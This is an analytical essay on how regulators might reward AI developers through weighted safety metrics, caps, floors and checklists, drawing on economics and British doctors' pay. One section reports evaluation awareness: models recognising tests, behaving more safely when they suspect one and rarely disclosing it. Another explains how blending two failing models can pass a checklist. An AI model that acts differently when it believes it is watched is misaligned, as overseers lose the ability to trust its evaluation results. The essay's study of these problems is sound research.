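Frankel and Kartik illustrate their result with three values of $b$. A naive regulator using scores from before the scheme would choose 1. One that kept re-estimating might settle at 0.7, where the weight is consistent with the data it produces. The best choice might be 0.6. These values fit a $k$ of about 0.87, which implies errors of 87%, 30% and 27%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from accounting for gaming at all, and the further cut from 0.7 to 0.6 adds only a little.

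That last cut, to 0.6, is also hard to maintain. Developers game less at the lower weight, so the scores become more informative, and a new study of them would support a weight of about 0.75. If the regulator raised the weight to that level, the gaming would return. The regulator therefore has to commit to 0.6 even though its own evidence would support a higher weight.

With several metrics, the best weights also depend on who responds to the score. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) considers an intermediary that combines several measures into one score, as credit-scoring companies do, while someone else decides what to do with it. For AI, a testing institute could publish the score and customers could act on it. To discourage gaming, the best score gives some metrics less weight than a user who saw them all would. It gives others more weight so that the total is still right on average.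 Users who see only the total cannot undo these adjustments.

Under Ball's main assumptions, a metric's weight should fall further if developers differ more in their ability to distort it. It should also fall further if the undistorted metric is more informative about true quality, presumably because there is more information to protect. A regulator that can commit to the reward, not just the score, should give every metric less weight than the best published score would. Ball cites a field experiment in which a rule designed to account for manipulation outperformed one that ignored it.

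Both models, however, consider only accuracy, not whether the weights encourage real work. Lowering the weight on a gameable metric discourages both gaming and the honest work that raises the metric. In the two-task example, cutting only the deception metric's weight from 10 to 8 ends the testing, but cutting both weights to 8 keeps 4.44 units of each task. Gaming on one metric is therefore another reason to lower the weights on competing metrics.

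Making a metric harder to game can also backfire. According to *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026), a partial improvement can increase gaming when the score sets a price or payment and most of its variation comes from gaming. People trust the improved score more, so a higher score earns more, and this stronger incentive to game can outweigh the improvement. A regulator that slightly improves a bad test should therefore wait before raising its weight.

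It could also look for a rule that gives nobody a reason to cheat. In *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) study such rules for allocating resources. They find that rules designed only for the best allocation typically still lead to falsification, which places a heavy burden on the people who have to engage in it. The error formula above omits this burden, and including it would favour a still lower weight.

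### Tests that models recognise

Models that recognise a test can also inflate their scores on it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that AI systems are losing some of the properties that make monitoring possible. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

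A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96% does not measure how much the scores are inflated. In an audit that comes closer to measuring this, Anthropic examined its models' internal states and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes these results but objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

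There is some evidence that models tend to look safer than they are when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. A regulator cannot correct for this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes British government testing in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

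The right response depends on why the model recognises the tests. If developers train their models on material that resembles the tests because high scores are well rewarded, a lower weight reduces the gaming, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. If recognition is a by-product of general ability, changing the weight does not affect it. The regulator should then trust the score less, as it would any inaccurate measurement, but it gains nothing by setting the weight lower than its data support.

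Recognition also weakens the incentive to do real work. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may get a nearly perfect deception score before anyone repairs it, so repairs would add few points. If a unit of effort adds half as many points as before, the regulator has to double the weight to keep the same marginal reward. Doubling the weight quadruples the variance of the reward. In the example, this raises the deception metric's noise penalty from 1 to 4, far beyond the 1.4 at which the formula stops applying. The regulator would need a higher weight to motivate the work but a lower one because the score is less reliable, so it needs a different weight less than it needs a test that models do not recognise.

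### Adjusting the weights every year

A regulator will probably get its first weights wrong, so it might plan to revise them regularly or leave room for judgement. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied how supervisors used such discretion at a large international retail bank, over several years of a bonus plan that used a balanced scorecard. According to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting, the supervisors ignored some measures on the scorecard, considered factors that were not on it and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

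The supervisors gave financial measures more weight than the others. They did not favour the non-financial measures that best predicted financial results, although economic theory suggests they should have. They gave more weight to measures with targets than to those without and, in most categories, more to objective measures than to subjective ones. This is only one bank, but the pattern is worrying for an AI regulator. If its officials behaved the same way, they would shift weight towards refusal rates and away from the judgements of people who had studied a model closely.

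A fixed rule for revising the weights would avoid favouritism. The regulator could raise the weight on whichever metric lagged in the previous year. Suppose it applies this rule to the developer for which deception testing is 1.2 times as costly as in the two-task example, raising the weight on deception testing and keeping the weight on misuse training at 10.

| Weight on deception testing | Misuse training | Deception testing |
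|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.26 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 7.41 | 2.70 |
| 12 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| 15 | 0 | 10.42 |

Two small steps almost balance the efforts, while one large step makes the developer neglect the other task instead. The more strongly the tasks compete, the smaller the steps have to be. If the interaction were 0.95 instead of 0.8, this developer would do both tasks only for testing weights between 11.4 and about 12.6, so a regulator that raised the weight from 11 to 13 would move the developer from neglecting testing to doing nothing else. If the tasks were perfect substitutes, almost any step would cause a complete switch like this.

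The same revision can make another developer's work less balanced. A developer with the opposite costs does mostly deception testing at weights of 10 and 10, and stops misuse training completely at 10 and 12. A regulator that changes the weights for everyone because one company neglects some of its work may therefore cause a different company to do the same. Changing the weights also only shifts rewards between existing metrics, so work that none of them measures stays unrewarded.

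Developers can also anticipate changes to the weights. If a low score this year means a higher weight next year, a developer gains by postponing some deception testing until it pays more, much like Holmström's salesperson who holds sales back until the next month. Postponing would be harder for a company that needs to fix its current model before release, but easy for research that has no deadline.

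Changing the weights also causes problems when developers game the scores. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a regulator might begin with a weight of 1 and replace it each year with the weight that best fits the latest scores. With $k$ at 0.87, the weights would be about 1, 0.53, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.74, slowly settling at 0.7. Developers would face a different reward each year, and the final weight would still be less accurate than a commitment to 0.6.

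Some revisions are still necessary. The old weights no longer produce the same incentives when a refusal rate approaches 100% and each further point takes more effort, or when a new tool halves the cost of deception testing. The regulator can announce in advance that it will respond to such changes, but not to a low score alone. It then has to measure costs and points per unit of effort, which is harder than reading the scores but gives developers less to exploit.

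A regulator can also learn about a developer's costs by changing the weights slightly. In the two-task example, when a higher reward for testing draws effort away from misuse training, the fall in training divided by the rise in testing is 0.8, which equals the interaction in the cost function. The regulator could watch both metrics and estimate how strongly the tasks compete without seeing the company's accounts. With real scores, noise would make the estimate less precise, and a new model or a change in the market during the year could move the scores in the same way. The regulator would do better to change the weights for some developers before others and compare the two groups, if the law allows it to treat them differently for a year.

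## Caps, floors and minimum rules

The schemes considered so far pay the same amount for every extra point on a metric, and a small error in that amount can lead the developer to stop working on a task entirely. Schemes in which the amount per point changes with the score can tolerate larger errors. Under a cap, points above a set score on a metric earn nothing. With a floor, the developer gets no reward until it reaches a set score, and under a minimum rule the reward depends only on the developer's lowest score across the metrics.

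### Capping the reward

In the two-task example, rewards of 10 for misuse training and 9 for deception testing lead to 7.78 and 2.78 units of effort. Suppose the regulator pays nothing for misuse training beyond 4 units. The developer then stops at 4, because another unit would cost something and earn nothing. Testing is now cheaper, since it competes with less training, and the developer continues it until its marginal cost reaches 9:

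$$t_2 + 0.8 \times 4 = 9, \qquad t_2 = 5.8.$$

Deception testing more than doubles, although the reward for it has not changed. The cap is meant to break the equality between marginal rewards. Misuse training earns a higher marginal reward than testing for the first 4 units and none after that, so it cannot draw away more effort than those 4 units take.

A cap can also work when the regulator does not know the developer's costs. Take developers A and B from the previous section, for whom the tasks are perfect substitutes and one task costs 1.2 times as much as the other. No menu of linear schemes gets both developers to do both tasks. But if each task pays 10 a unit up to a cap of 3.5 units, both developers do 3.5 units of each, because even the last unit of the more expensive task costs only 9.24. Ederer and colleagues recognise that nonlinear schemes can solve this problem in principle,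 but avoid them because the best ones can be very complex and hard for agents to understand. A cap is simpler, but it has to be low. With caps of 8, developer A would do 8 units of misuse training and only 0.28 of testing.

Low caps reduce the total amount of work, but the regulator does not choose where the freed effort goes. If both tasks in the original example are capped at 4, the developer does 4 units of each, and total effort falls from 10.56 to 8. If a third task competes equally strongly with both of the others, the caps lower the cost of its first unit from 8.44 to 6.4. If the developer's own researchers make studying model internals worth 7 a unit to the company, it will now do 0.6 units of that work. But if capability work worth 8 a unit is also available, the developer will do 1.6 units of that instead.

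### Where to set the cap

A cap naturally belongs at the score beyond which the metric stops tracking safety. For example, a refusal rate may track safety up to 95%, while the last few points come from refusing harmless requests. Rewarding those points would be wasteful even if no other task competed for the effort.

Engineers who train language models often combine several reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers for different qualities. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that beyond a certain score on each reward model, further gains went with worse answers. Their method adjusts the weight given to each reward model during training to keep every score within its useful range. They also found that these thresholds depend on how the scores are correlated, so a cap chosen for one metric alone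 may be wrong once the regulator adds another.

Those engineers could repeat the training and check the results against a separate evaluation. A regulator has fewer chances to experiment, and the right cap may change with each new model. If models learn to recognise a deception test, a score of 90% may no longer be good evidence of how honest they are.

A second objection is that progress stops at the cap. A developer that could go further with little effort has no reason to, so different developers bunch at the same score. This makes it harder to tell a company that barely reached the cap from one that could easily have passed it. Noise in the score makes the stopping point less sharp, because the marginal reward becomes the weight times the probability that the final score will be below the cap. If good and bad luck are equally likely, a developer that expects to land exactly on the cap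 still earns half the usual reward for another unit.

A gradual taper avoids the sudden stop. Suppose the first unit of each task pays 15.56 and the marginal reward falls by 1 with every unit done. The developer again does 5.56 units of each. If the regulator underpays deception testing by 1 per unit, the developer does 4.96 units of it and 5.80 of the other task. Under linear rewards, the same error gives 2.78 and 7.78. The taper pays about 142 in total and the linear scheme 111, though a licence fee could recover the difference. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar shape for training language models, with a reward that has an upper limit, rises quickly at first and then levels off.

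### Ceilings on British doctors' pay

The best evidence on caps comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which has paid British family doctors for measured quality since 2004. At first it covered more than 150 measures and supplied 20–25% of a practice's income. Most clinical measures had both a floor and a cap. *Mind the gap!* gives the example of a drug treatment for certain heart patients. A practice earned nothing until 25% of these patients received the drug, and its payment then rose steadily to a maximum of 10 points at 70%.

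The caps were supposed to represent the highest practically achievable level of care. *Setting performance targets in pay for performance programmes* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2014) reports that nobody formally defined that level, and that the health department and the doctors' association negotiated the first caps. Average scores soon exceeded the caps on 66 of 71 clinical measures, but no cap changed between 2007 and 2011. The association resisted increases to protect practices' incomes. An AI regulator that negotiates its caps with a few large developers could face the same resistance.

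Doctors who cared only about the payments would have stopped at the caps. Doran and colleagues consider the extra work consistent with professional motives. Uncertainty may also have contributed. *Uncertainty about the effort-performance relationship in threshold-based payment schemes* (Oxholm, Kristensen and Sutton, 2018) finds evidence that doctors who were less sure how effort would affect their scores did more unpaid work. Some of the work above a cap may therefore be done to avoid falling short of it, and developers could do less of it as they learn to predict their scores.

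Improvement still slowed under the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies and compared recorded care with what earlier trends predicted. One year after a reward began, the median measure was 6.1 percentage points above its trend, but after three years it was only 0.7 points above. The caps may be one reason, but care was already improving before 2004, and measures that started high had little room to rise.

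When the government raised some caps, the practices below them responded most, as the theory predicts. *The tougher the better* (2015) estimates that performance rose by 13.22% among low-performing doctors, 0.24% among high performers and 1.77% on average. But higher reported scores did not always reflect better care. In 2006 the cap for prescribing beta blockers to heart patients rose from 50% to 60%. Among the 1,748 practices that had scored between those levels, the average reported score rose by 11.1 percentage points, while actual prescribing rose by only 1.9 points. Practices could exclude patients they judged unsuitable, and the share they excluded rose from 15.8% to 25.8%.

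*Impact of 'Stretch' Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* examined a local scheme with more demanding targets and similarly found that most of the improvement came from excluding more patients, with no discernible gain in overall clinical quality. Developers could raise their scores the same way if they could ask a regulator to drop test prompts as ambiguous or unfair. Before raising a cap, the regulator should lock the list of prompts or count every excluded prompt as a failure.

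Researchers advising the government proposed a rule to replace the yearly bargaining. Each cap would equal the score that a quarter of practices had beaten two years earlier, up to a maximum of 95%. The 95% limit was meant partly to keep doctors from overtreating patients to reach a perfect score. One practice among thousands can do little to move such a cap, but if the rule were applied to five AI developers, the second-best score would set the cap, and a company might hold back to keep future caps low. The rule also bases the cap on what others have scored, and the metric may stop tracking safety at a different level.

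The government adopted a version of this rule for 20 measures in 2013, but it set the floors 40 percentage points below the caps. Most practices had similar scores, so they were already near the top of that range. On one cholesterol measure for diabetic patients, the median practice scored 81.3% and the new cap was about 85%. Most practices could earn at least 90% of the maximum without improving. The amount at stake therefore depends on both the cap and the floor.

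### Work outside the scheme and withdrawn rewards

A cap is supposed to leave effort for other valuable work. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues compared 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities at 148 English practices in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*. In the incentive scheme's first year, 22 of the rewarded activities improved faster than before, while the unrewarded ones as a group kept to their earlier trend. By the third year, the unrewarded activities had fallen below trend. Rates of unrewarded measurements, such as checking cholesterol in patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6% lower than predicted.

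Rewarded care had levelled off by then, so if the caps had freed much effort, unrewarded care should have been recovering. Perhaps keeping the rewarded scores high took as much work as raising them, or the spare time went elsewhere. The comparison is not decisive, because every practice joined the scheme at once and the earlier improvement might have slowed anyway. Unrewarded care also kept improving in absolute terms. Ho and colleagues report a median shortfall of 1.9 percentage points for unrewarded measures after three years, but that figure comes from one study, also of 19 activities, so it is probably not separate evidence.

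Once every developer has reached a metric's cap, further improvement earns nothing whether the regulator keeps the metric or retires it. If the regulator keeps it, however, a developer still loses money if its score falls below the cap. In Ho and colleagues' review, the median measure was 10.7 percentage points below its trend one year after a reward was withdrawn and 12.8 points below after three years. For measures with data on both the introduction and withdrawal of a reward, the loss after withdrawal was generally at least as large as the initial gain.

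Scotland dropped the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that 12 of 16 measures fell relative to England within a year, and 10 were still lower after three years. Recorded care plans for people with serious mental illness fell by 40.2 percentage points. Doctors recorded these plans by ticking a box, so care itself may have fallen less than the recording of it. But blood pressure control in patients with hypertension also fell by 13.7 points, and foot screening for people with diabetes fell by 22.8. Flu vaccination showed no significant difference after three years.

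Restoring a reward may reverse the loss that follows its removal. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found that checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use among people with serious mental illness changed immediately when the incentive scheme dropped them and again when it restored them. A regulator that wants to make room for new metrics should therefore keep a capped reward on the old ones, or at least keep measuring them so it can act if they fall.

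### Floors

Kaplan and Norton, in *Using the Balanced Scorecard as a Strategic Management System*, propose setting minimum scores on the most important measures and paying no bonus to a manager who misses any of them, so that managers don't neglect part of the scorecard. Budde argues that they need not worry about this, but assumes a balanced scorecard and the best possible weights, so floors are useful mainly to a regulator that has neither.

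In the two-task example with rewards of 10 and 9, suppose the developer gets nothing unless it does at least 4 units of each task. It then does 6.8 units of misuse training and exactly 4 of deception testing. Its return after costs is 51.1, compared with 51.4 without the floors, so the extra testing lowers its return by only about 0.3. It would do those 4 units even if testing earned no reward, because it would still have to do them to earn the reward for misuse training.

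This makes a floor powerful, but one set too high can end safety work at a small company even as it raises it at a large one. If both tasks pay 10 per unit and both floors rise to 6, the developer in the example complies and does 6 units of each. A smaller company with twice the developer's costs would do 2.78 units of each task without the floors. Meeting them would cost it 129.6 for a reward of 120, so it does neither task.

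In *Performance thresholds, effort, and risk-taking*, Campos-Mercade, Currarini and colleagues find in theory and in an experiment that thresholds raise effort above its usual level, but that optimal effort does not rise steadily with the threshold. In their theory, the effect on risk-taking is ambiguous. An AI developer just below a floor may find a risky new training method worth trying, because a worse score would bring no further penalty.

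A floor can be less severe if it applies only to its own metric, as in the doctors' scheme. If the maximum payment and the cap stay the same, raising such a floor increases the reward for each percentage point above it. For the heart drug, spreading 10 points over the range from 25% to 70% gives 0.22 points per percentage point, while a floor of 40% would give 0.33. However, practices far below the floor might stop trying.

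### Paying for the lowest score

A minimum rule rewards balance directly by paying only for the lower of the two efforts. Suppose the regulator pays 20 for each unit of the lower effort. The developer gains nothing by putting more effort into one task than the other, so it does $t$ units of both and earns $20t - 1.8t^2$ after costs. This is largest at $t = 5.56$, the same effort as under linear rewards of 10 and 10.

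The schemes differ when the regulator has misjudged the costs. The table adds a developer for which deception testing costs 1.2 times as much as in the example. Each pair lists misuse training first. Every scheme except the taper and the minimum rule pays 10 per unit.

| Scheme | Efforts with the example's costs | Efforts with dearer testing | Reward paid to the first developer |
|---|---|---|---|
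| Linear | 5.56 and 5.56 | 9.26 and 0.77 | 111 |
| Caps at 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 80 |
| Taper from 15.56 | 5.56 and 5.56 | 5.82 and 4.09 | 142 |
| Floors at 4, no reward if either is missed | 5.56 and 5.56 | 6.16 and 4 | 111 |
| 20 times the lower effort | 5.56 and 5.56 | 4.59 and 4.59 | 111 |

Under the minimum rule, the cost difference reduces the amount of work but leaves it balanced, assuming perfect measurement. If two metrics have independent, normally distributed noise of the same size, the lowest score of a developer with equal efforts will be on average about 0.56 standard deviations below its true level. With ten such metrics, the gap is 1.54 standard deviations, and chance alone determines which metric scores lowest. The reward under the two-metric rule also varies about 36% more than under linear rewards of 10 and 10, so a risk-averse developer would want more compensation.

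The minimum rule fails badly when one score cannot be raised. Suppose models can detect the deception test, and the deception score stays at the equivalent of 2 units of effort whatever the developer does. The developer then does 2 units of misuse training and stops, because a higher refusal score would not raise the minimum. With a linear reward of 10, it would do 10 units of misuse training.

The regulator also has to put all the scores on one scale. If refusal rates run from 90% to 99% and honesty scores run from 40% to 70%, the lowest raw score will always be honesty. The regulator therefore has to decide, for example, which refusal rate counts as equal to an honesty score of 60%. That decision affects effort in much the same way as the choice of weights, so the minimum rule still requires judgement.

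Euro NCAP, which awards new cars in Europe up to five stars, has used minimum scores in this way. To earn a given number of stars, a car had to reach a set percentage in each of four areas. In 2017 the Fiat Punto scored 51% for protecting adults, 43% for children and 52% for pedestrians, but it received no stars because it scored 0% for driver-assistance technology, which an average of the four scores would not have shown. The Punto dated from 2005, and Fiat stopped making it in 2018. The rule gave Fiat little reason to improve the other three scores on a model so near the end of production unless it also added the missing technology.

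A softer version of the minimum rule exists in language-model training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward so that improving a poor answer counts for more than improving a good one, then add the transformed rewards. The sum is high only if the answer is good in every respect. A developer paid this way would gain most from improving its weakest metric, but would still gain from improving the others if it could not raise that one.

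### Rewarding joint success

The minimum rule resembles the joint-success schemes of MacDonald and Marx, in whose model the agent has private information about its preferences. According to Ederer and colleagues' summary of the result, the best scheme links the rewards for the two tasks more strongly the more the principal needs both.

The link is weak at low levels of effort. Suppose each unit of effort in the two-task example adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success on its task, and the regulator pays a prize only if both succeed. With equal efforts $t$ and a prize $R$, the developer expects

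$$R\left(\frac{t}{10}\right)^2 - 1.8\,t^2.$$

Both terms grow with the square of effort, so a prize below 180 produces no work, and one above 180 produces 10 units of each task, enough to make success certain. These extremes depend on the invented numbers, but in general a developer rewarded only for joint success has no reason to work on one task if it expects to fail the other. Small separate rewards for each task would give it a reason to start. MacDonald and Marx's result allows these, since it reserves only the large rewards for joint success.

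### Checklists that must be passed in full

Regulators often use floors with no further reward, letting a developer into the market only if it meets every item on a checklist. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when rewards based on test evidence can enforce such a requirement. In its model, a developer pays an entry fee and chooses from a menu of licences, each paying an amount that depends on the evidence. The regulator wants every compliant developer to expect a profit and every non-compliant one to expect none, so that non-compliant developers choose to stay out.

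The paper proves that a regulator can enforce a rule only if the set of non-compliant evidence is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random blend of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. A checklist usually violates this condition, even if the regulator could enforce each item separately.

Suppose a developer's system must pass at least three-quarters of the misuse tests and three-quarters of the deception tests. One of its models passes 95% of the misuse tests but 60% of the deception tests, and another has the opposite scores, so neither qualifies. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined service passes 77.5% of both and meets both requirements. To keep out the two models, the regulator must not offer any licence that pays either of them more than the entry fee on average. But the average payment to the combined service lies between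 the average payments to the two models, so no licence can pay the service more than the fee either. The regulator must therefore admit a failing model or turn away a service that passes. A requirement on the lower of the two scores has the same flaw, since combining the models raises that score from 60% to 77.5%.

Singh and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulation with three prohibited patterns of evidence. A regulator that checked for each pattern separately licensed a developer that mixed the three equally, while a regulator that prohibited all mixtures of them did not.

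One suggested workaround is for the regulator to prohibit every blend of non-compliant models, which keeps out all the developers it wants to exclude but also some compliant ones. If the tests in the example use separate prompts, the two pass rates must add up to more than 175 percentage points. A model with 80% on both would fail, while one with 100% and 76% would pass. This turns the strict version of the checklist into an equally weighted sum, which again lets a high score make up for a lower one.

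The other workaround is to replace the requirement with one that satisfies the condition, such as a weighted average of accuracy across groups instead of accuracy for the worst-served group. This also lets strong results offset weak ones, which a checklist is meant to prevent.

The theorem assumes that the regulator sees only the service's outputs and relies on developers to exclude themselves. A regulator that can inspect the system can require every model behind the service to pass each test separately, and can refuse entry to any developer that won't comply. Such a regulator can still use checklists, but the theorem gives it a reason to test the component models as well as the finished service.

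## Safety work that no metric captures

Adding a metric, changing a weight or setting a cap affects only work that changes a score, so none of these can reward unmeasured safety work, such as research on a model's internals. For cases like this, Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the principal may do best to pay nothing for the work it can measure.

### The argument for paying nothing

Applied to AI safety, the argument rests on three premises:

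1. Some essential safety work moves no metric.
2. That work competes with measured work for the same effort.
3. The developer would do some of it without any reward from the regulator.

If all three hold, any reward for measured work draws all effort away from unmeasured work, so the best reward is zero.

Holmström and Milgrom prove this as Proposition 1 of their paper, with the example of a contractor remodeling a home. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The proof assumes that the job is worthless if the contractor entirely neglects the unmeasured part, even if the work is on time, and that effort on the two parts is perfectly substitutable. It also assumes that the contractor enjoys working up to a point, and so will do some work for a fixed payment.

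The proof compares three contracts. Under a fixed payment, the contractor works until further work becomes a burden and doesn't mind how they divide the time. The homeowner can therefore ask for the best division, and the job has some value. Under a bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on finishing early pays more than an hour spent on anything else, so the contractor spends every hour on it and the job is worth nothing. Under a penalty for punctuality, the contractor ignores the deadline and also works fewer hours than under the fixed payment. The fixed payment is the best of the three, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

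Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so rewarding speed puts quality at less risk. Another explanation, which the two economists acknowledge, is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void a deadline. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that contracts are sometimes incomplete for a similar reason. The parties leave out terms they could enforce because enforcing them would distort behaviour that the contract cannot cover.

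An AI regulator that accepted the whole argument would stop rewarding refusal rates and honesty scores. Before doing that, it should check how much the conclusion depends on each premise.

### When some reward is still best

Suppose a developer does 5 units of safety work unpaid, and any work beyond that costs it half the square of the excess. Measured and unmeasured work are perfect substitutes, and each unit is worth 10 to the regulator as long as the developer does some of both. With no reward, the work is worth 50. A reward of 10 per unit of measured work raises total effort to 15 units, all of it measured, at a cost of 50. If measured work is worthless on its own, the regulator gets nothing for its payment. If it keeps its full value, the surplus is 100, twice as much as without the reward. When the reward is set to the value of measured work on its own, the regulator should offer it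 only if measured work keeps more than about 62% of its value once the unmeasured work stops.

Refusal training probably passes this test for current models, since it prevents some misuse whether or not anyone understands the model's internals. It might fail for a much more capable model that could hide its aims from every behavioural test. So the argument for paying nothing is stronger for future systems than for current ones.

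Perfect substitution matters just as much. If the tasks compete less than perfectly and the developer does some of both, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on the measured task, leaving out noise, is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces, which is 0.8 with the costs of the two-task example. If a unit of either kind of work is worth 10, an extra unit of measured work adds 10 but displaces unmeasured work worth 8, so the best reward for it is 2. The table gives the best reward for other cases, with measured work still worth 10 per unit.

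| Value of unmeasured work | Strong competition (0.8) | Weaker competition (0.5) | Complements (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 | −2 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

A negative reward would mean fining a developer for a higher refusal rate. Holmström and Milgrom point out that an agent who can lower their measured performance without effort would do so to avoid the fine. The best available reward is then zero, even if the metric is perfectly accurate and the work it measures is valuable.

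The third premise is easy to overlook because it makes no difference in models with a single task. If a developer would do no unmeasured work without being paid for it, reducing the rewards for measured work cannot lead it to do any. In the two-task example, cutting both rewards from 10 to 9 would then lower effort on each task from 5.56 to 5 units, with no benefit to the regulator.

Conversely, a strong unpaid motive makes strong rewards safe. Holmström and Milgrom cite fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee has a reason to look after the restaurant because they benefit from its long-term value. A large bonus for this month's sales could lead a salaried manager, who has no such stake, to neglect the restaurant.

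AI developers probably fall between the two. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that competition leads firms that build on language models to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the underlying model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of a safer model. That company is also best placed to study the model's internals, so the commercial motive for this work may be weak, and the regulator has no metric with which to strengthen it.

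### A third task in the example

To see how the premises combine, let research on a model's internals be a third task in the two-task example. It moves no metric, but the developer's own motives make each unit worth 8.5 to the company. Every pair of tasks competes with the same strength, 0.8. The developer does research until its marginal cost reaches 8.5, so

$$t_3 = 8.5 - 0.8\,(t_1 + t_2),$$

or zero if that would be negative. Only the total amount of measured work matters, however the developer divides it.

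| Rewards (misuse training, deception testing) | Misuse training | Deception testing | Unmeasured research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 10 and 0 | 8.89 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 10 and 10 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 0 |
| 9 and 9 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 1.73 |
| 8 and 8 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 4.81 |

With only a misuse metric, a little research still gets done. When the regulator adds a deception metric at the same reward, measured work rises from 8.89 to 11.11 units and the research stops. The two metrics are now perfectly balanced, and the regulator sees deception testing rise from zero to 5.56 units, but it has no score that would show the research has stopped. The extra metric does harm here, whereas under the congruity index it could at worst be useless.

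The regulator can avoid the harm by lowering the rewards when it adds the metric. With rewards of 9 and 9, the developer does both measured tasks and more research than it did with a single metric rewarded at 10. Compared with rewards of 10 and 10, the regulator loses 2.65 units of measured work and gains 1.73 units of research. If the values of the two kinds of work add up, this is worthwhile only if a unit of research is worth at least 1.5 units of measured work.

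It also depends on how much the developer's motive is worth, which the regulator cannot observe. If it were worth 8 instead of 8.5, rewards of 9 and 9 would still produce no research, and the cut would only reduce measured work. Lowering rewards also makes capability work relatively more attractive, so the developer may move some of the freed effort out of safety altogether.

### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

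The example assumes that people neglect work when nobody measures it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2015) tested this assumption with 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China, who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but inspected at most 5% of the products and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every worker's output.

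Each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target for about a day, and received only a letter of encouragement on another day, in random order. In one session, the bonus added about 40% to the average worker's base pay. It raised output by 16.2% compared with the letter, but the defect rate rose by 72.4%.

Nearly all of this came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a significant loss of quality only among flat-rate workers. By analogy, a regulator's first rewards might divert more effort than later increases, at least where the market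 does not already pay for the same scores.

The experiment supports diversion but not the extreme result. Average defect rates rose from 0.9% before the experiment to 1.6% under the bonus, so the workers still did most of the careful work. Output also rose, even after subtracting defects. Quality in these jobs was useful and partly competed with speed, and under those conditions some reward remains best. A few days on a production line are weak evidence about how a company plans research over several years.

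Hong and colleagues think earlier studies found weaker effects because employers could observe the unrewarded work. An earlier experiment with a similar bonus in one of the same factories found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could see the quality. In another study, referees for an economics journal received money for sending in their reports on time. Their recommendations to editors, who knew their identities, remained as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

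Hong and colleagues therefore advise employers to observe unrewarded work and perhaps publicise it, even if they cannot pay for it. An AI regulator could let auditors read a developer's internal research without scoring it. The letter of encouragement offers some support for this, since it raised output by about 9% with no significant increase in defects once the researchers allowed for differences between workers. But it worked only on workers paid a flat wage, and it encouraged work the factory already measured.

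### What keeps safety work unmeasured

Some limits on measurement are permanent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews proofs that, in general, no finite set of observations can certify that an AI system will stay aligned across an unlimited range of situations. For some architectures, no algorithm can decide this either. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that people can verify narrow properties of restricted systems.

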